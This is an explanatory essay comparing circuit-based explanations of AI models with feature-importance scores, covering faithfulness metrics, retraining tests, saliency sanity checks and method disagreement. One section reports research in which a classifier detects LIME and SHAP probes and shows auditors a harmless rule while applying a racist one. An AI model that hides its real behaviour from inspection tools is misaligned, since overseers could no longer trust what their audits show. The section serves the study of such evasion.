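# Are circuit-based explanations of AI models more faithful than feature-importance scores?

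## What do the two kinds of explanation say about a model?

An explanation of an AI model's answer describes what led the model to give it. Researchers have two main ways of producing one. Feature-importance methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Circuit analysis identifies the patterns of activity that arose inside the model between input and output, and how those patterns affected one another. Importance scores are older and more familiar, but many circuit researchers believe that circuits more closely reflect what a model really does.

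Suppose a doctor tells a language model about a patient who is thirty weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of the abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. The doctor asks which one further symptom to ask about, and the model answers "visual disturbances". A feature-importance method would return a ranked list of the findings, perhaps with pregnancy first, blood pressure second and the headache some way below. A circuit account describes the steps between the findings and the answer. The findings activate an internal pattern that stands for preeclampsia, a word that appears nowhere in the doctor's question. Preeclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy whose main sign is high blood pressure. That pattern activates others that stand for the symptoms of preeclampsia, including visual disturbances.

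The list is invented for illustration, but the chain is real. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, and reported it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they suppressed the preeclampsia pattern, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis, gallbladder disease. They caution that the symptoms were textbook ones, that this is a single brief case study, and that their method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Still, the case shows that a chain can include a diagnosis nobody typed, whereas a ranked list is limited to what the doctor typed. A doctor who thinks that diagnosis is wrong can then see which step to dispute.

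### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a row of numbers, multiplies and adds them using quantities called weights, often sets negative results to zero, and passes a new row to the next layer. Training determines the weights, which then stay the same for every patient. The numbers that flow through the network, called activations, change with every input. A neuron is one position in such a row.

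Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict one token at a time. Each token starts as a row of numbers that passes through the whole model and is called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. If *h* is the state of the stream at some point, an attention layer turns it into *h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*), and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then turns that into *h′* + MLP(*h′*).

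Attention layers move information between tokens. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), attention connects "plays" to "Jordan" elsewhere in the sentence. MLP layers process each token's row separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

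*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that, setting aside a rescaling step, the state of the stream at any depth equals the starting row plus the sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. A researcher can therefore pick out one contribution and study what it did.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can sometimes work out the calculation by finding what each neuron responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle and others that respond to dogs' heads. But they also discuss a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images that researchers generated to excite this neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it was not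 responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, which detects windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. A layer can represent many more concepts than it has neurons because, although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, it has exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition makes the network harder to interpret, however,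 since a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own, so polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Whatever the cause, the neuron is often the wrong unit of analysis, and circuit researchers have mostly moved to a different one.

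### Two meanings of "feature"

That different unit is called a feature, which is confusing because the word already had another meaning. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that in traditional machine learning a feature is an attribute of the input data, whereas in circuit research it is a property the network encodes internally. The doctor's blood-pressure reading is an input feature, while the pattern that becomes active when a text concerns preeclampsia, whether or not the word appears, is an internal feature.

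More exactly, an internal feature is usually a direction in the space of activations, which means a fixed set of weights for combining neurons. Suppose a layer had only three neurons and the weights for "preeclampsia" were 0.8, 0 and 0.6. If the neurons' activations were 2, 5 and 1, the strength of the feature would be 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The second neuron has the highest activation but doesn't affect the result, because its weight is 0. Real models have thousands of neurons in each layer, and not every concept fits this scheme. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation and list several types of representation that are not simple directions.

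The label on an internal feature is a human judgement. Researchers collect passages of text that activate the feature and name it after what the passages share. There is some evidence that clinical concepts can be found in this way. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) used clinical notes and the billing codes experts had assigned to them to search eleven open models for internal representations of clinical concepts. It reports dedicated representations in all eleven and finds that they causally drive the models' behaviour. This supports the idea that models contain concepts like those in the middle of the preeclampsia chain, but finding a concept inside a model does not show how the model gets from a patient's symptoms to an answer.

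### Methods that score the input

The main feature-importance methods date from the 2010s. One is the saliency map, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2014. It scores each pixel by the gradient, which is how fast the model's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. A heatmap of the scores, drawn over the image, shows which parts the output is most sensitive to.

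Integrated gradients is a 2017 refinement of plain gradients. A gradient measured only at the actual input can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, just as one more degree of fever may not change a diagnosis that is already nearly certain. The method therefore starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, moves in small steps to the actual input, and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

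LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many copies of the input with parts missing, run the model on each copy and fit a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies more if they resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows a doctor that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards the prediction while "no fatigue" counted against it.

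SHAP returns a similar list, but its scores and the model's average prediction must add up exactly to the model's output. It divides the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for this patient among the input features. If the average risk were 10% and this patient's were 45%, SHAP might assign +25 points to blood pressure, +15 to pregnancy and −5 to age, since 10 + 25 + 15 − 5 = 45. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of this same additive form, and that only one way of setting the scores satisfies three conditions they considered desirable.

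All these methods return a number for each input feature, so they can only express what their list of features allows. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Ranking image patches by presence or absence cannot show that the model relies on the tone, because the tone is in every patch. The scores also leave out the steps between input and output. The same ranking could fit the doctor's model whether it inferred a diagnosis along the way or had memorized that questions about pregnancy and high blood pressure tend to end in "visual disturbances".

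### Methods that describe the inside

A circuit is a subset of a model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The behaviour may be a whole task, such as comparing two numbers, in which case researchers check the circuit against a set of examples. It may also be one answer to one prompt. A doctor treating a patient would need this second kind of explanation.

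Research on circuits began with image models. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that internal features are the basic units of a network and that the weights between them form circuits people can understand. They called these claims speculative but gave examples, such as how one layer of InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from simpler ones in the layer before. Researchers then applied the approach to language models, at first building circuits from whole components such as attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). Circuits made of learned internal features came later, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) credits them to Dunefsky and colleagues in 2024. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums and developed separately from other research on explaining AI. This probably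 helps explain why "feature" has two meanings.

One of the two tools that made the newer circuits possible is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns to rewrite each row of activations as a combination of a few active internal features, out of thousands or millions, and to rebuild the row from those few. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something a person can recognise.

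A sparse autoencoder gives a readable description of the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder gives a readable substitute for one step of its computation. The transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output, again using a small number of active features. Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders with 30 million features in total to draw a diagram for each prompt, called an attribution graph, that shows which features affected which others. The transcoders do not reproduce the original layers perfectly, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis about the real model and test it by suppressing features in that model, as they did with preeclampsia.

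The distinction between circuits and importance methods is not always sharp. Researchers can use the same gradient calculations to score internal features as to score pixels, and Barez and colleagues accept that importance methods then start to overlap with circuit work. Circuits still differ in that they include the intermediate steps, and researchers can intervene on those steps to see whether the answer changes.

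### More faithful, more useful, or both

Sawant and Krejčí make the usual case for circuits, which is that older methods describe only the relation between inputs and outputs, while circuit analysis tries to find the algorithm itself. Barez and colleagues agree that analysing a model's mechanisms supports stronger claims than the other approaches they survey, but add that it takes a lot of resources, is often incomplete and doesn't guarantee control over the model.

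Circuits might be better than feature-importance scores in two ways. They might be more faithful, meaning that they reflect more accurately what the model did. They might also be more useful, meaning that a clinician who has a circuit makes better decisions, for example by catching a wrong answer that she would otherwise have accepted. Circuits could have either advantage without the other.

A printout of every weight and activation would be perfectly faithful but would help no one. Lundberg and Lee observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that complex models need a separate, simpler one because people cannot follow the original. Accurate information about a model's internals also does not always lead to better answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four ways of using a language model's internals to correct its mistakes on 400 medical triage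 cases that physicians had adjudicated. The mistakes were failures to flag patients who needed urgent care. The two models' internal representations were nearly perfect, but the methods still could not correct the errors. The experiment tested only automatic repair, not whether doctors would benefit from seeing the internals.

An explanation can also be useful without being very faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. LIME only roughly approximated the model's behaviour and used no information about its layers, but this was enough to show that the classifier should not be trusted.

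A false explanation can still help by accident. A chain of steps that includes preeclampsia might remind a doctor of a diagnosis she had overlooked, even if the model reached its answer by rote. Her patient would benefit, but she would not have learned whether to rely on the model next time.

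## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out this distinction for language-processing systems and complained that many researchers confused the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

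### Why approval is not evidence

A doctor who finds an explanation sensible is comparing it with how she would have reached the answer herself. She can't compare it with the model's reasoning, because if she already knew that, she wouldn't need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a paper on saliency maps, gives the example of a model that recognises a car partly by the road underneath it. A heatmap that highlights the road is correct for this model, but it would fail a test that compared it with a hand-drawn outline of the car.

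Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlight content words and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. The case is extreme, but the same thing happens to some degree whenever explanations tend to look better for correct answers.

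There is also some evidence that the explanations that best match human judgment are not always the most faithful. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer. They scored words using gradients, LIME, and attention weights, which determine how much each token counts when the model combines them. Attention agreed best with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, but LIME did best on six of the seven on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness based on removing words. For film reviews, attention scored 0.42 on agreement with people and 0.13 on comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.28 and 0.19.

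Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will diverge from the model on some inputs, and a critic can almost always find one. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. This requires a numerical measure, and researchers have proposed several.

### Removing parts of the input

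Most tests of importance scores rest on the idea that if a word really mattered, removing it should change the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues turn this into two formulas. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted answer given the full input *x*. Let *r* be the part of the input with the highest importance scores, and *x*∖*r* the input without that part. Then

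comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*∖*r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

Suppose a model is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are gone. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A high value is good, since it means the model lost something it was using. If the model were 65% confident given only the highlighted words, sufficiency would be 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. Here a low value is good, since it means the model needs little else. (Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.)

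Importance scores are continuous, but both formulas require a cut-off between important and unimportant words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

Deletion and insertion curves apply the same idea to images. For a deletion curve, Petsiuk and colleagues gradually remove pixels, starting with the most important, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good heatmap makes the probability drop sharply, so the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, they start with a heavily blurred image and restore the most important pixels first, so a good heatmap gives a large area.

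A researcher who removes a pixel has to put something in its place, and the choice matters. Petsiuk and colleagues use blur for insertion because the classifier may classify an oval patch of photograph on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The two curves may also favour different heatmaps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

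### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

All these measures share a weakness. When most of a photograph's pixels are greyed out, a model trained on whole photographs may become less confident because it has lost information it was using, or only because the picture is unlike those it was trained on.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of intact images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on images degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and accuracy fell to 0.5% mainly because the original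 model had not been trained on such images.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher uses an importance method to score the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring share with the average colour, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each setting and compared the results with random removal. If a method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are removed at random. Plain gradients and integrated gradients failed this test. Only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates of importance beat the random ranking.

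Retraining solves one problem, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) object in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. For example, an X-ray classifier might rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, and a heatmap might correctly highlight that label. A new model trained on images without the label might learn to use the lungs instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count the correct heatmap as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model has changed, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information is gone. They suggest removing pixels in stages to look for sudden drops. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps.

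### Better scores for the same explanation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia and colleagues showed how easily this could happen to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They put an ordinary text classifier in a wrapper with a second network, which detects whether the input is a whole text, only the highlighted words, or the text without those words. For a whole text, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual output. For the highlighted words alone, it outputs complete confidence in the predicted answer, and for the text without them, it outputs zero confidence in it.

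The wrapper left the predictions and explanations for whole film reviews unchanged, but it raised the comprehensiveness score of the attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without it.

A wrapper of this kind changes how the system reacts to damaged text, but not how it handles complete patient notes, which is what a doctor wants to know about. The wrapped system arguably does depend on the highlighted words in a way the original did not, but only when the text is damaged. Comprehensiveness mixes behavior on complete text with behavior on damaged text, so it is a poor basis for comparing explanations of different models, even if nobody would use such a wrapper in practice. It is a safer guide to which of two explanations better suits the same unmodified model, though the problem of unfamiliar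 inputs remains.

### Removing parts of the model

To test a circuit, researchers leave the input whole and ablate the model's internal parts instead. Usually they ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit can still do the task.

A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In one version of the test, researchers run the model on a similar sentence with unrelated names and save its activations. They then run it on the original sentence but replace all activations outside the circuit with the saved ones. The saved activations contain general information about grammar and shops but nothing about Mary or John, so any preference for "Mary" has to come through the circuit.

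Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, express the result as a fraction. Let *m* be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, before it converts scores into probabilities. Let *N* be the full model, *C* the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Then

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

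Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 4.0, the circuit alone by 3.5 and the fully ablated model by 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.0 / 3.5, or about 0.86. Subtracting 0.5 removes the preference that remains even when the whole model is ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and a score of 1 means its preference is as strong as the full model's. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

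The full model always scores 1, so a high score means little unless the circuit is small. Mueller and colleagues therefore test circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model upwards, and plot faithfulness against size. They summarise the curve in two ways because, they argue, researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. The area under the curve rewards methods that find the parts that help the model do the task. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, even when the circuit does the task better than the model. A doctor investigating a wrong answer would care more about the second measure, because she needs to see the parts that pushed the model away from the right answer.

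*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to find circuits, uses both summaries, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the second. The numbers still have to be interpreted carefully, because Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate a model can change them a lot.

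### Same output, different mechanism

The formula above works for a circuit made of the model's own parts. But an attribution graph, such as the one for the preeclampsia case, describes a replacement model, in which transcoders replace some of the original layers. The replacement model can produce the same output as the original through a different computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms put a list in the same order.

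A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if a change made inside it has the same effects as the same change made inside the real model. Suppose the real model infers preeclampsia from the symptoms and uses that to reach the answer "visual disturbances", while the replacement links the symptoms directly to the answer. Both give the doctor the same answer, so comparing outputs on ordinary questions would not reveal the difference. But if researchers suppress the preeclampsia pattern in each, only the real model's answer changes.

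Olah built a small example in which the original network only computes the absolute value of each number in a list. When 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated list, a transcoder trained to imitate the network developed a feature for that list, although the original network treats it like any other. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and a network this simple can't show how often the problem arises in language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a case closer to the preeclampsia one. In a toy model whose true workings were known, transcoders that write to several layers at once could turn a chain of many steps into a sum of short, direct paths while still matching the model's behaviour.

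### Why the scores have no common scale

The 0.3 from the film review and the circuit's 0.86 come from different tests, so they don't show that the circuit is nearly three times as faithful. To measure comprehensiveness, researchers remove the words that the explanation picks out, and a larger change in the model's output means a better score. The circuit test instead removes every internal part that the explanation leaves out, and the score is better when the output changes less. Sufficiency is closer to the circuit test because it also keeps only what the explanation names, but it removes words rather than parts of the model.

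The units also differ, since comprehensiveness is a fall in probability and the circuit score is a share of a difference between raw scores. Converting the raw scores to probabilities changes the result. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, preferences of 4.0, 3.5 and 0.5 would correspond to probabilities for "Mary" of about 98%, 97% and 62%. For the same circuit, the formula would then give about 0.97 instead of 0.86.

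Even if the two scores had the same units, they would measure different things. A list headed by pregnancy and high blood pressure could get an excellent comprehensiveness score whether or not the doctor's model had inferred preeclampsia. A circuit could score close to 1 over a hundred similar patients without showing which of this patient's symptoms counted most. To find out which explanation is more faithful, researchers have to use both to predict the same thing, such as what the model will do after a particular change.

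## What does an importance score measure, and how far can it be trusted?

An importance score is useful only to someone who knows what it measures, and the popular methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one input feature on the model's output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values take the difference between the model's output for a patient and its output for a reference case, and divide it among the input features. A doctor who mistakes one kind of score for the other can reach a wrong conclusion even if the method worked as designed.

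### Gradients and integrated gradients

For a model *f* and an input *x*, the gradient score of feature *i* is

∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

A gradient score is the slope of the model's output as feature *i* changes and the other features stay the same. If the model were 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the scores would be 3 and 2 for every input. In a neural network the slope varies from one input to the next, so a gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to the input where it was computed.

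Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for each degree of fever up to two degrees, and nothing beyond that. For a patient with three degrees of fever the gradient is zero, because a slightly higher or lower temperature wouldn't change the risk. But without any fever the same patient's risk would be 20 points lower. Integrated gradients recovers those 20 points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the score as

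IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here *b* is the baseline, and α goes from 0 to 1 as the input moves in a straight line from *b* to *x*. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the first factor is the distance the feature moves. For the feverish patient, the slope is 10 over the first two thirds of the line and 0 over the last third, so the average slope is 6⅔ and the score is 3 × 6⅔ = 20.

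The scores of all the features sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), so each score can be read as a share of the output only relative to the baseline *b*. If the baseline is a black image, *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel's score is zero however much it affects the output. An X-ray classifier could rely on a completely dark patch, such as the trapped air beside a collapsed lung, and the heatmap would leave that patch blank.

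### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features and the payout is the model's output. Let *N* be the set of all *n* features, and let *v*(*S*) be the output when the model has only the features in the set *S*. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

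where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the features in *S*. The first bracket is the probability that, if the features arrived in random order, exactly those in *S* would come before *i*. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes on arrival.

Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP only approximates the exact values. It also needs values to replace the missing features, because most models cannot run with gaps in their input. It can take these from other patients in the data, but this can produce impossible patients, such as a pregnant ninety-year-old. It can instead take them only from patients who match this one on the features already present, but then a feature that the model ignores can still get a score, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using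 Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out. For example, a model might use height and ignore weight, but a patient's weight is a clue to her height, so including it changes the expected output.

### Three models with the same scores

Take a model with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, which might stand for high blood pressure and protein in the urine. The patient has both, so her input is (1, 1). The baseline is a patient with neither, (0, 0). With two features the Shapley formula reduces to

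φ₁ = ½ [*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})]

One possible model computes AND, so it outputs 1 only if both signs are present. Another computes OR, so it outputs 1 if at least one is present, and a third outputs the average of the two inputs. In the AND model, blood pressure contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. In the OR model, it contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, which also gives 0.5. In the averaging model, it contributes 0.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is 0.5 there too.

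| Model | Output for (1, 1) | Shapley values | Output after removing one input | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Now suppose the urine result was a mistake. Once it is corrected, the AND model would drop its warning, the OR model would keep it, and the averaging model would be halfway between. The doctor can't tell from a SHAP chart which of these will happen, because the chart is the same for all three. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 and 0.5 for all three models if AND is written as *x*₁*x*₂ and OR as *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂.

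Defenders of Shapley values have a good reply, which is that nobody has to stop at one number per feature. For two features, the interaction value is

*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({1}) − *v*({2}) + *v*(∅)

The interaction value is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the average. A positive value means that the features have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that their effects overlap. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) extends the idea to any number of features and keeps the scores summing to the output. Each feature gets credit for what it does alone, and the interaction value covers the remainder. The sum is 0 + 0 + 1 for AND, 1 + 1 − 1 for OR, and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 for the average.

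So the three models look identical only when we compare single-feature scores. However, the number of interaction values grows quickly. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and a clinical note of 1,000 tokens forms 499,500, before counting groups of three. Researchers also disagree about how to define interaction values. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several definitions and notes that the older Shapley interaction index no longer sums to the output once it includes pairs.

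More interaction values would still not show how a model computes its output. Integrated gradients has a property called implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines as depending only on the mapping from inputs to outputs. Shapley values have it too, since their formula uses only the model's outputs. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would therefore get identical scores, even if they worked differently inside. The designers of these methods intended this, because they did not want incidental details of architecture to affect the scores.

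### Scrambling the network

A heatmap can also depend very little on the model it is supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until all the weights had been replaced. At each stage they redrew the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

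When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network, the maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarser map. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Those pictures stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model.

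In an integrated gradients map of a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost as soon as the randomization began. The outline probably survived because the formula multiplies the average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the bird's shape shows up in the map even when the slopes are noise. A radiologist looking at such a map could easily think that the network had found the right structure.

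In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. The researchers point out that if an explanation of CT scans did not change when the diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

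Later work found that guided backpropagation can pass the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the task. It used images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The original photographs may have been a poor test because most had one obvious object for any network to pick out. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to it.

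Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, reports that its maps change a lot under randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But such a change shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights in some way, which may still be the wrong way. Plain gradients, for instance, pass Adebayo's test but did no better than a random ranking of pixels in the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues.

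### Hiding a racist classifier

LIME and SHAP do not use gradients, but they depend on how the model treats altered inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this dependence to get a discriminatory model past a regulator.

Their main example used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. They wrote a classifier that used only race and labelled every African-American defendant high-risk. Then they trained a detector to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create. The system applied the racist rule to records the detector classified as real, and a harmless rule based on an invented feature unrelated to race to those it classified as artificial.

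LIME ranked the invented feature first for every test defendant. For one defendant, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight for the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42. The trick worked on SHAP for 84% of defendants, and for 67% when the harmless rule used two invented features. It worked less often on SHAP because SHAP's scores must sum to the output, which tends to spread them over several features when no single one explains the result. The model built to fool SHAP also made errors in identifying real records, so it followed the racist rule for only 91% of defendants.

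The attack closely resembles the wrapper Hsia and colleagues used to inflate comprehensiveness scores. Slack and colleagues did not test gradient-based methods. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), which aims to protect LIME and SHAP from this attack.

Most hospitals buy software from honest developers, who would not add a detector. SHAP can still mislead about these developers' models, because it may average over a model's responses to patients as unrealistic as the pregnant ninety-year-old.

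### When methods disagree

Data scientists who apply several explanation methods to the same prediction often find that the methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy favoured refusal in one method's explanation and approval in another's.

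Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement for six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the Florida data, which in their version had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on text. When two methods each listed the top 11 words in a news article, in most cases fewer than 10% of those words appeared in the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

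Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the fever example, the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients gives 20, and both are correct. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes work that treats eight common methods as versions of one procedure. Each fits a simple model to the complex one near the input, but they differ in how they define "near" and how they penalise errors. Krishna and colleagues' results on the Florida data fit this account. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but agreement across the two pairs was poor. Plain and smoothed gradients measure sensitivity, while the other two methods measure something closer to a contribution.

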